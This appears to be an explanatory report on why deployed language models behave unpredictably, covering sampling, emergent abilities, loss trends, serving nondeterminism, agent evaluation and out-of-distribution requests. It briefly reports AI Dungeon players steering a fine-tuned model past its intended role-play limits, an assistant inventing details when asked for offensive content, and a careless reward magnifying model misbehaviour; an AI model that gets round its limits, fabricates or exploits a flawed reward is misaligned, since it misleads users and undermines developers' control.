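# Unpredictable behaviour of deployed generative models and how to tell when it is anomalous

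## How generative models produce output and why it is hard to foresee

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, sound or other data resembling the data it learned from. The most widely used are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies that deploy these models, either to the public or inside other software, need to predict what the models will do. With conventional software, they can consult a specification and the code that implements it. With a language model, they have much less to consult, because engineers wrote the procedure that trained it but not the rules that turn a particular request into a particular reply. There are also far too many possible replies to list. Companies must therefore find other ways to work out what to expect and to decide when a surprising reply is a sign of trouble.

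### From a request to a reply

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Given a request, the model computes a score for every token in its fixed vocabulary, which commonly has 100,000 or more, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, and adds it to the end of the text. The model computes new probabilities for the next token, and the process repeats until the software draws a special end token or the reply reaches a length limit.

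A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If token *i* has the score *z_i* and the temperature is *T*, the probability of drawing that token is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take a delivery company's chatbot that has so far written "Your parcel should arrive on", and suppose that at temperature 1 the model gives "Monday" 60%, "Tuesday" 30% and "Friday" 10%. At temperature 0.5 the same scores yield about 78%, 20% and 2%; at temperature 2 they yield 47%, 33% and 19%. At zero the formula breaks down, and the software simply takes the most probable token every time. (Even then a deployed service can return different replies to identical requests, because of how its hardware carries out the arithmetic.)

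The model computes each new set of probabilities from all the text so far, so one random draw affects everything after it. If the model happens to draw "Friday", the next sentence may well apologise for the delay. Two replies with the same first five words can go on to say entirely different things.

The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, a program runs the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and at each position checks how much probability the model gave to the token that came next. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its scores, to raise that probability. The penalty at each position, called surprisal, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability. It is about 0.7 for a token that the model gave 50%, and 4.6 for one that it gave 1%. The average penalty is the loss. Researchers also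 report perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was on average as uncertain as someone predicting a fair coin toss.

During pretraining, the model picks up whatever helps it predict the text, without being given specific goals such as learning arithmetic, French or good manners. Developers then train it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material (fine-tuning) and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, models learn in this second stage to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants, among other things. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, distinguishes the stages more sharply in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), where he describes pretraining as creating a system with latent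 capabilities that are hard to predict, and the later techniques as drawing some of them out.

### How many replies there are

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000^500, or 10^2500, possible replies of 500 tokens (roughly a page), compared with about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

That figure overstates the difficulty, because nearly all of those sequences are gibberish to which a trained model gives almost no probability. A fairer count includes only plausible replies. If the model's choice at each step is on average as uncertain as a coin toss, there are about 2^500, or 10^150, of them. If the choice is much narrower, with a perplexity of 1.1, there are still some 5 × 10^20 plausible replies to a single request, and requests vary as widely as replies do. Testing can never cover more than a tiny fraction of these possibilities. Testers can hope to learn how often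 replies of a certain kind occur, but somebody has to define those kinds beforehand.

### Predictable loss, unpredictable particulars

Language models are also hard to foresee because their makers do not know in advance which abilities training will produce. The number of possible outputs would not be enough to cause this difficulty, since a fair die thrown 500 times also has a vast number of possible histories and its behaviour is well understood. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), written at Anthropic when GPT-3 was still a reference point, gave an early and full statement of the problem. It described a paradox in which a developer could forecast a model's loss with great accuracy and still not know what the model would be able to do, what people would ask of it, or what it would produce in reply. The paper broke this claim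 down into four features.

Smooth general scaling is predictable. When developers increase a model's size, training data and computing power in the right proportions, loss falls along a power law, which appears as a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. The fit holds over several orders of magnitude. Because lower loss tended to go with better results on many tasks, a company could estimate how much a given investment would improve a model, which made large training runs much easier to justify.

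The second feature is that specific abilities can appear abruptly as models get larger. On three-digit addition, every version of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters was right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter version was right 8% of the time and the 175-billion-parameter version 80%. On a multiple-choice test of knowledge where guessing earns 25%, DeepMind's Gopher scored below 30% at every size under 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion. Ganguli and colleagues compare this with the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than single days. Any one task is a small part of what a model does, so performance on it can change quickly while average performance over all text changes slowly.

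Inputs are also open-ended, so an ability may stay unknown until somebody types the request that brings it out. The makers of the game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any subject. To show how an unwelcome ability might go unnoticed, researchers gave language models short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and had them predict who would reoffend. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool. When the descriptions included race, the model's rate of false alarms was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones; for COMPAS the ratio was 1.92. The researchers think nobody should use a language model for this, and they attach heavy caveats to the data. They argued that the ability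 and its bias had come with scale, and that both would have gone unnoticed if they had not looked for them.

The last feature is that outputs are open-ended even when the request is fixed. When asked for something offensive, one assistant listed offences committed by other AI systems and made up some of the details. Yet the paper also found that the toxicity of generated text rose smoothly with model size. A property can thus follow a regular trend across many outputs even though any single reply is unpredictable, and most attempts to forecast a deployed model's behaviour rely on this difference.

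### Are the jumps real?

The second feature is the most disputed. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many apparent jumps come from how researchers score the models. The usual score for addition is all or nothing, so a sum with one wrong digit counts the same as nonsense. They found that GPT-3's arithmetic improved far more gradually under a measure that gives partial credit.

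A model's accuracy on whole answers can jump like this even when its accuracy on each digit rises steadily. Suppose that an answer has three digits and that a model gets each one right with probability *q*, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability *q*³, so accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to values of *q* of about 22%, 43% and 93%. (Real digits are not independent, because of carrying, so this is only an illustration.) GPT-3 also had no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the steepest part of the curve is a line drawn between two points, and the accuracy of models between those sizes is unknown.

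Even if partial credit shows a model improving gradually at addition, a customer who needs a correct invoice has no use for two correct digits out of three. For that customer, the system did go from useless to fairly reliable between one size and the next. Partial credit would have given warning only to someone who had already thought of testing addition, chosen a suitable measure and tracked it across smaller models. For abilities that nobody has thought to test, there is no curve to extrapolate. Gradual improvement does seem to refute the idea that something must change suddenly inside the model, at least for tasks like addition. It does less to weaken the claim that matters for deployment, that people will be surprised. Scoring near misses where possible is still a useful habit for testers.

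### Does the predictable half still hold?

OpenAI's post of November 2026 provides data for checking the other half of the 2022 thesis against four more years of models. It gives the loss of the company's base models, which have been through pretraining only, on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce major mathematical results. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

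*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the fall in loss. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The multiple depends on the method of fitting, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten. A forecast that extended the earlier line for a year past the break would have been too high by 0.13, which is more than the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

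This does not refute the scaling laws, which relate loss to the resources that go into a given training recipe. METR's plot tracks loss over time, so it also reflects every change of recipe and budget. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks an ordinary explanation is enough for the break: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied the accumulated research and computing power all at once. OpenAI likewise gives most of the credit to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the sample of code is small and that the company changed its token vocabulary partway through the series, but doubts that the acceleration is an artefact of the measurement. The scaling laws could therefore be used to predict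 the return on a known recipe, but not when the next recipe would arrive.

More seriously, loss has become a poorer guide to what the finished model can do. In December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures and compared them with a capability index that combines many benchmarks. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had the same loss, 0.279, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on the index. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and o1 had a loss of about 0.904 and o3 had a loss of 0.902, yet they scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than any of these, 0.876, but scored only 137. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, which happens after developers measure pretraining loss.

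Conversely, METR sees no break in the capability indexes to match the one in OpenAI's loss. According to Techkoll, three METR researchers hypothesise that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that improvements in this ability can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss.

The half of the thesis about unpredictability has held up better than the other half. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not know what they will be and says the company may not be testing for them.

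### Four things that look alike

To someone monitoring a deployed model, all of this appears as an unexpected reply. Suppose the delivery company's chatbot tells a customer that a parcel will arrive on Friday, when staff expected it to say Monday. At least four things could have happened, and they call for different responses.

The Friday reply may be random, if Friday had a 10% chance of being chosen. In that case, sending the same request a few hundred times would produce a mixture of days in stable proportions, and the company learns almost nothing new about its model from the single reply. The proportions may still be unacceptable, and a lower temperature would change them.

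The request may also have been unfamiliar. For example, the customer might have written in a mixture of Welsh and English and pasted in a customs form, when the company's tests included nothing similar. A request is unfamiliar only relative to a particular collection of examples, so one that is new to the company's test set can still resemble much of the model's training data. When a request is unlike those in the tests, earlier test results are weak evidence about how the model will handle it, though the reply may still be correct.

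A third possibility is that the model did what its training and instructions lead it to do, but nobody had foreseen it. For example, the customer may have mentioned being away until Thursday, and the model gives Friday nearly every time a request contains such a remark. The response follows a regular pattern that a tester could have found by trying the right input. The AI Dungeon players and the recidivism experiment both revealed this kind of behaviour. Repeating the request or restarting the server will not make it go away.

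Finally, the system may have a fault, meaning that some part of it is not running as its engineers intended. For example, a software update might have cut the tracking data out of the text that reaches the model, which then invents a plausible day. The sign of a fault is that a correctly configured copy of the system behaves differently when given the same request.

These explanations can overlap. An unfamiliar request may spread the probabilities more widely, so that the replies look more random, and a fault may only raise the probability of Friday from 10% to 25%, which no single conversation would reveal. The border between a fault and a lawful response is also less clear than the parcel example suggests. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's warning that Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and that a careless reward in just one can magnify misbehaviour. A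 model trained with such a reward works exactly as trained, but the training did not go as intended. Whether that counts as a fault depends on whether "the system" includes the training process.

To tell the four apart, the company first has to find out how much replies vary and why, before it can say that any one of them is unusual. It can then set bounds on what to expect by testing altered requests and new data and by estimating how often a given behaviour will occur. Only then can it define which departures from those expectations count as anomalies, which is harder for open-ended text than for, say, the temperature of a boiler. Alarms come last, because an alarm built on an unsettled definition will go off for reasons its operators cannot interpret.

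## Measuring how much answers vary when the same request is repeated

The delivery company can measure how much its chatbot's replies vary by sending the same request many times and tallying the replies. To interpret the counts, it has to know why the replies differ. The chatbot may be designed to pick its tokens at random, or the hardware may round sums differently between runs. The surrounding software may also send the model different text each time without anyone noticing.

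### Random draws

Deliberate sampling is the most familiar source of variation and the easiest to control. The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers. As Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken*, two copies of a model will therefore produce the same sampled reply if they start from the same seed, text and settings and their calculations give the same results.

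Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but not every service offers this option. According to *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, some reasoning models (models that write out long chains of working before they answer) do not accept the setting. OpenAI's GPT-5 does not let users choose a temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) therefore ran GPT-5 three times on the same 43 software requirements. Totals often stay steady while individual results change. Here, the success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases stayed the same for only 33 of the requirements.

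### Why the order of a sum matters

Identical requests can get different replies even at temperature zero, because computers keep a limited number of significant digits and round after every operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4 from left to right gets 1004, rounds it to 1000, then adds the other 4 and rounds to 1000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, then 1008, which rounds to 1010. Real hardware keeps more digits but has the same problem. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, includes a list of eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals.

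Every token's score is the result of a long series of such sums, so changing their order can alter the score's last digits. This matters only when the top tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two runs of one model that agreed up to a certain word. For the next word, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The software always picked the most probable token, so the two replies diverged from there.

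### Why other people's requests matter

Thinking Machines Lab's post shows that a popular explanation for why the order differs between two identical requests is mostly wrong for language models. According to this explanation, a graphics processor (GPU), the chip on which most models run, does thousands of calculations at once and adds up the results in whatever order they finish. But the programs that compute a model's reply normally avoid adding numbers this way, and multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives the same result every time, down to the last bit.

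The number of requests the server handles together does change. GPUs work most efficiently on many requests at once, so the server gathers recent requests into a batch, which may contain two requests at night and sixty at noon. When the batch is large, each GPU core can work through whole sums. When it is small, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software splits each sum into parts, spreads them over several cores and adds the partial totals at the end. This groups the same numbers differently, as in the example with the two fours. The server would return the same results if it received exactly the same batch again, but a customer can't know or control who else is using the service.

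A system is batch-invariant if a request's result does not depend on which or how many other requests share its batch. To see what happens without this property, Horace He asked the open model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Most of the divergence must have happened later, since this first split produced only two versions.

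He then replaced the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, with batch-invariant versions that always add in the same order. All 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test, a smaller model, Qwen-3-8B, generated 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each. This took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds with a version that had a better attention kernel.

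The Feynman test used one prompt and one model, and its 80 different texts did not necessarily make 80 different claims, since Queens is in New York City. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) better measures how often such differences matter. Two models answered the 1,319 school maths problems of the GSM8K benchmark at temperature zero under three loads: 8 problems at a time, 64 at a time, and all at once. With ordinary serving software, changing the load altered the text of 790 replies from Qwen3-30B and 484 from Llama-3.1-70B, but it altered the final answer to only 33 problems (2.5%) for Qwen and 16 (1.2%) for Llama. Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% for Qwen and between 94.6% and 94.9% for Llama, because some answers went from wrong to right while others went from right to wrong.

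Batch-invariant kernels do not always stop answers from varying. Serving software also splits long prompts into chunks, reuses stored work from earlier requests and guesses several tokens ahead to save time. *Vosti* (2026) argues that determinism has to hold across the whole serving system, since even a consistent kernel will give a different result if the engine feeds it different input.

### Hardware and number formats

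Yuan and colleagues measured how much the choice of machine affects models' answers. They ran four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature zero on five sets of maths and programming problems. Each model ran in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They repeated this in three number formats. BF16, a common choice for serving, keeps 7 bits of a number's fractional part, FP16 keeps 10 and FP32 keeps 23.

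Accuracy varied most for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, on the 2024 AIME, a maths contest. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 configurations was 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. The contest has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three answers. On a set of 500 maths problems, the same model's accuracy varied by about 1 point, but the text of more than 90% of its replies diverged somewhere in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. The length of its AIME replies had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens, which could change what a company pays for a reply even when the answer stays the same. The accuracy of the two models that do not write long chains of working varied by less than 2 points on the AIME.

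FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues therefore built LayerCast, which stores the model's parameters in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It used 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4%.

Two runs can produce the same text from different token probabilities, so comparing texts misses some of the variation. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran each test 50 times alongside other requests, on four models and four types of GPU, and compared the probabilities up to the point where any of the texts diverged. For about 90% of the leading candidate tokens, the probability varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs. For about 1%, the range reached 5%. Nearly all the substantial variation was in tokens with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9.

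The formula that turns scores into probabilities explains this pattern. At temperature 1, a small change δ in one token's score changes its probability *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*)δ. For a token at 50% that is 0.25δ, and for a token at 99% it is 0.01δ, 25 times less. The scores varied by similar amounts whatever the probability, and the size of the effect was much the same for every model and GPU. If that holds more widely, models differ in stability mainly because some write longer replies or split probability between tokens more often. Fu and colleagues suggest that a tester could then estimate a model's sensitivity from a single run by looking for points where the top tokens have similar probabilities. This would save a lot of computing, but they propose it as an implication of their results and have not shown that the estimates are accurate.

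Fu and colleagues found that larger batches made the probabilities vary more, but Yuan and colleagues found that smaller ones did. The two experiments used different ranges of batch size, and one ran on single GPUs while the other ran on two or four. Neither result is a reliable rule for a company's own servers.

### When the request is not really the same

The company's chatbot software combines the customer's message with instructions, the earlier conversation, any stored notes about the customer and the latest tracking data, and the model receives all of this as one text. If a tester types the same question on Monday and again on Tuesday, the parcel has moved in the meantime, so the model gets a different request. Hydari and Iqbal list other things that can change between runs of an agent, a system in which a model uses tools over several steps. A search may return new documents, a database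 row may change, a tool may time out and trigger a retry, or the provider may switch to another version of the model, and fixing the seed doesn't prevent any of these changes.

A tester can rule out these causes by saving the complete text that reached the model and every result the tools returned, then replaying both. If the replies still differ, the cause is the sampling or the arithmetic. If they stop differing, the cause was the surrounding software or the outside world, and changing the model's settings would not have helped.

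### How one token changes the rest

A single changed token affects everything after it, just as a different random draw would. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B's replies to 350 requests run one at a time with its replies to the same requests under load, with 512 tokens per reply. The two versions usually matched for hundreds of tokens at the start, and some matched all the way through. After the first mismatch, they seldom agreed again for more than a token or so. Comparing tokens by position exaggerates the difference in meaning, because one extra word shifts the position of everything after it.

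If each token has a chance *f* of flipping, and flips are independent, the chance that two runs have diverged after *n* tokens is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If *f* is 1 in 10,000, the chance that a repeat differs is 9.5% over 1,000 tokens, roughly a two-page answer. Over 100,000 tokens, which an agent can get through on a long task, the chance is 99.995%. A rate that a chatbot's users would hardly notice therefore makes an exact repeat of a long agent run practically impossible.

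Measurements by Gond and colleagues suggest that 1 in 10,000 is a reasonable order of magnitude for ordinary chat. Their system checks generated tokens against a reference calculation and found 96 mismatches in 4,096 chat replies averaging about 192 tokens, or about 1 in 8,000 tokens. For requests that included long scientific papers, the same model's rate was about 1 in 240. Flips cluster where tokens are nearly tied, so they are not really independent, and the formula is only a rough guide to any particular request.

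### Agents

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an agent's success rate varies between identical runs. They had three models try to fix 500 real software bugs from the benchmark SWE-Bench-Verified, using two different sets of tools, both at temperature zero and at each model's recommended temperature. They ran each configuration ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart, depending on the configuration. A company that tested two products once each could easily mistake a gap of that size for a real improvement.

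Temperature zero did not narrow the spread. For DeepSWE-preview with the simpler set of tools, it moved the first difference between two runs from token 5 to token 56 in the typical case, which is still very early in a long attempt. *M-GATE* reports that temperature zero greatly reduces variance, and that the remaining variance is limited to the few items where the model's top two options are nearly tied. That is plausible for short answers in a language test, but an agent that writes thousands of tokens will encounter many such ties. Temperature zero also lowered DeepSWE-preview's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%, while another model, Devstral-2, did about equally well at both settings.

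In one case, two runs at temperature zero wrote the same 93 tokens about a bug in the web framework Django. One then continued with "Let me search", looked inside a single file, put its change in the wrong place and broke the program. The other continued with "Let me check", searched the whole directory, found the right place and fixed the bug.

An average success rate does not show whether an agent solves the same third of its tasks every time or every task a third of the time. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend two further measures. If an agent succeeded in *c* out of *m* runs of a task, then for *k* runs picked from those *m*,

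pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of the *k* runs succeeded, and pass^k is the chance that all of them did. With three successes in ten runs, pass@5 is 92% and pass^5 is zero. Averaged over all 500 bugs, DeepSWE-preview with the richer set of tools scored 34.4% on a single attempt, 52.9% on pass@5 and 15.5% on pass^5. A programmer who can run the tests and try again benefits from the higher figure. If the delivery company lets an agent issue refunds, it should look at the lower one.

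How stable an agent appears also depends on what the tester compares. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran 19 office tasks ten times each on six models at temperature 1, with simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same input. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the order of tool calls and 0.69 for the details passed to the tools. The final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time. Model and task combinations with more stable tool sequences were right 90% of the time, against 61% for the rest. Stability in the details had no clear link with success. Easy tasks probably produce both stable sequences and correct results, so a stable sequence may not show that an agent is working properly. Yagubyan also recommends watching the first two steps, where 60% of the divergence began, but that figure may not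 apply to longer tasks, since even the hard tasks took only about three tool calls on average.

### How to run a repeat test

The tester first has to decide what counts as the same reply. Replies to the parcel question could count as the same if they give the same delivery date. For an agent, the tester would compare the action taken and its important details, such as the amount of a refund. Requiring identical text is right only for checking whether the serving system is deterministic.

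The next step is to hold everything else fixed, as far as possible:

| Source of variation | On the company's own servers | Through a hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | Fix the seed, or use temperature zero | The same, where the service allows it |
| Batch size | Switch on a batch-invariant mode | No control; spread repeats over busy and quiet hours |
| Hardware and number format | Keep the GPU type, GPU count, format and software version | No control; record the date and any version label |
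| Context and memory | Replay the full saved text | Replay whatever the company itself sends |
| Tools and live data | Replay recorded results | The same |

A thousand repeats sent to a hosted service in one quiet hour may all be processed in similar batches, which would make the system look steadier than customers will find it. A second round should then use the production settings that customers will experience, with live tools and the normal temperature. The first, controlled round helps explain any variation in the second.

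The number of repeats needed depends on what is being measured, but ten are enough to reveal gross instability. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models each multiple-choice question ten times and counted a model as consistent on a question if at least nine answers agreed. At low temperature, small models were typically consistent on 50% to 80% of questions. At temperature 1, Llama-3-8B was consistent on only 11%, although its overall accuracy varied by just 0.6 percentage points between runs.

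Ten repeats cannot say much about less common replies. If the chatbot says Friday 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance that ten repeats will not include a single Friday, and a 74% chance that at least nine will agree on something else. To estimate a proportion *p* from *n* independent repeats, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the Friday replies that means 6 percentage points either way with 100 repeats and 3 points with 400. (Very rare replies need other methods.)

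Comparing two versions of an agent takes repeated runs of the whole benchmark. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation σ, then to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

runs. With σ at 1.5 points, the middle value that Bjarnason and colleagues observed, this gives 9 runs for a difference of 2 points and 36 for a difference of 1 point. The formula covers only the noise between runs of the same tasks. It does not show whether the better version would also be better on different tasks.

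The report should give the number of repeats, the settings in the table, and the share of repeats that produced each outcome. Yuan and colleagues also ask for error bars and the average length of the answers. An average score should come with the share of individual requests whose outcome changed, because many of these experiments found that the average stayed steady while individual answers varied. For agents, the report should also give pass^k alongside the average.

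### Should model servers be deterministic?

Thinking Machines Lab's post treats the variation that remains at temperature zero as a bug that engineers can and should fix. Deterministic serving lets a company reproduce exactly the output that a user complained about, and check whether an update changed anything. It can also help with reinforcement learning, which goes wrong if the system that generates the practice answers and the system that learns from them compute different probabilities for the same tokens. In a test by Xin and colleagues, the training score of a small model fell from 0.733 to 0.436 with ordinary software, and reached 0.843 when the two systems computed exactly the same probabilities.

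Until recently, the main objection to deterministic serving was that it was slow. Gond and colleagues found that the deterministic mode of SGLang, a popular serving program, reduced throughput by 24% to 36%. In one test, a server handling 11 requests produced 931 tokens a second. When one of those requests needed a deterministic reply, all 11 had to use slower kernels, and output fell to 415 tokens a second. Their own system produced 911 in the same test. It generates text at full speed, rechecks it only for requests that need determinism, and redoes whatever does not match. Xin and colleagues published a method in November 2026 that makes every request deterministic. It takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes. The slowdown is therefore a much weaker objection than it was a year earlier, although results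 match only as long as the model, hardware and settings stay the same.

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) object on principle to making a model give the same reply every time. They argue that a language model defines a distribution of possible replies, which a single fixed reply conceals. An evaluator who sees one safe answer at temperature zero may miss a dangerous answer that would appear once in a few hundred samples. Joshi and colleagues would rather have stable meaning and stable proportions of different replies than outputs that are identical bit for bit.

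They are right about evaluation, but most of their argument is against testing with one reply per request, and deterministic serving doesn't require that. A batch-invariant server can still sample different replies by changing the seed. Xin and colleagues generated 512 replies at temperature 1 with fixed seeds, and every one came out the same when they replayed it in different batches. An evaluator with such a server can draw 1,000 replies from 1,000 seeds, study their distribution, and replay any that look alarming. Rounding noise is a poor substitute for sampling because at temperature zero it reveals an alternative only where two tokens are almost tied, so a reply with a 10% chance under normal sampling might never appear. Their objection does apply to a company that tests its chatbot at temperature zero and then releases it at 0.7.

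A deterministic chatbot can still be unpredictable, because knowing that a second run will match the first doesn't help anyone foresee the first. With batch-invariant kernels, He's thousand texts about Feynman were all identical, but the only way to find out what they contained was to run the model. Each run shows the answer to one exact request, and the next customer will word the question differently. Consistent answers can also be wrong. In tests by Pinhanez and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B at temperature 0.3 answered 98% of the questions consistently, and its consistent answer was wrong on 18% of all the questions.

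## Checking whether requests are unlike what the model was trained on

Before relying on its earlier tests, the company needs to check whether a new request is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the examples in some reference set. For a classifier, the obvious reference set is its training data. Suppose the company trains a program to sort photos of parcels into damaged and undamaged, using 20,000 photos from its own warehouses. A photo of a parcel on a dark doorstep is out-of-distribution. An engineer can confirm this by looking through the 20,000 photos or by calculating the new photo's distance from its nearest neighbours among them.

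It is rarely possible to check whether a request is unlike what a language model was trained on. Most leading developers do not disclose which parts of the web they used, and the text is too vast to read and touches on almost every subject. Outside researchers use public collections of web text as stand-ins. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used two of these, C4 and the Pile, to estimate how often various tasks appeared in the training text of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The estimates often predicted how well the models performed, but not always. Among ciphers that shift each letter by a fixed number of places, a shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, yet GPT-4 was better at shifts of 1 and 3. One possible reason is that GPT-4's training text contained a different mix of documents.

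### Three reference sets

The company can compare a request with the model's pretraining text, its fine-tuning examples, or the company's own test set, and the results can differ. Suppose a customer asks for a limerick explaining why a parcel is stuck at customs. The web has plenty of limericks and customs advice, so the request is similar to text the model saw in pretraining. But if the company fine-tuned the model on old support conversations and tested it on 500 typical questions, the request is probably unlike the examples in either set. Conversely, a question about the internal status code "K47" may appear in the support conversations and the tests, although no public web page mentions the code.

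A request unlike anything in the pretraining text may call for knowledge or skills that the model lacks. If a request resembles the pretraining text but not the fine-tuning examples, the model probably has the skill, but the behaviour and limits it learned in fine-tuning may not carry over. This is how AI Dungeon's players got past its fantasy role-play. If a request is unlike only the test set, the company lacks evidence of how the model will respond, but the model may still handle it well.

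### Rare versions of common tasks

Anyone who can decode a cipher that shifts letters by one place or by three can also decode one that shifts them by two. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same 100 English sentences in each of the 25 possible shifts, along with the size of the shift and an example. It decoded 82% of the sentences correctly for a shift of 1, 76% for a shift of 3, and at least half for a shift of 13, which is a convention on online message boards. It decoded only 2% for a shift of 2 and less than 3% for each of the remaining shifts. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the three most common in C4, a dataset of web text.

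GPT-4's mistakes could be fluent. It decoded one message in a shift cipher (shift of 12) as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", when the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". A user who saw only GPT-4's reply would have no reason to doubt it.

Other tasks showed the same pattern. GPT-4 formed 76% of acronyms correctly from the first letters of words but only 3% from the second letters. It sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which comes up about 150 times less often in C4. Reverse order is unlikely to be harder in itself, because GPT-4 scored 82% when sorting numbers into ascending order and 80% when sorting them into descending order, and the two orders come up about equally often in web text.

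Later models have closed much of this gap. In a 2024 follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, the same researchers tested o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It formed first-letter acronyms correctly 100% of the time and second-letter ones 99.9% of the time. The difference returned on harder tasks, such as sorting words that all began with the letter *i*. On ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% when the decoded sentence was improbable to 92% when it was probable. It also used far more tokens on second-letter acronyms than on first-letter ones, even though it got nearly all of both right. A tester can therefore use the length of a model's working as a sign that a type of request is unfamiliar, even before any answers go wrong.

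Models differ in how rare a task can be in the training data before they fail to learn it. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers inserted an artificial task into the training data at different frequencies. Larger models learned much rarer tasks than smaller ones, and models learned common tasks before rare ones. Models also learned the task less well when the same number of examples arrived in widely separated clumps.

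Rare words can have a similar effect to rare tasks, but the size of the effect varies. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested six base models with yes-or-no grammar questions about sentences built from common or very rare words. On one rule about words such as "himself", average accuracy fell from 90.5% with common words to 72.6% with the rarest. On one type of subordinate clause, it barely changed, from 80.6% to 80.4%.

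### Tokens that hardly appeared in training

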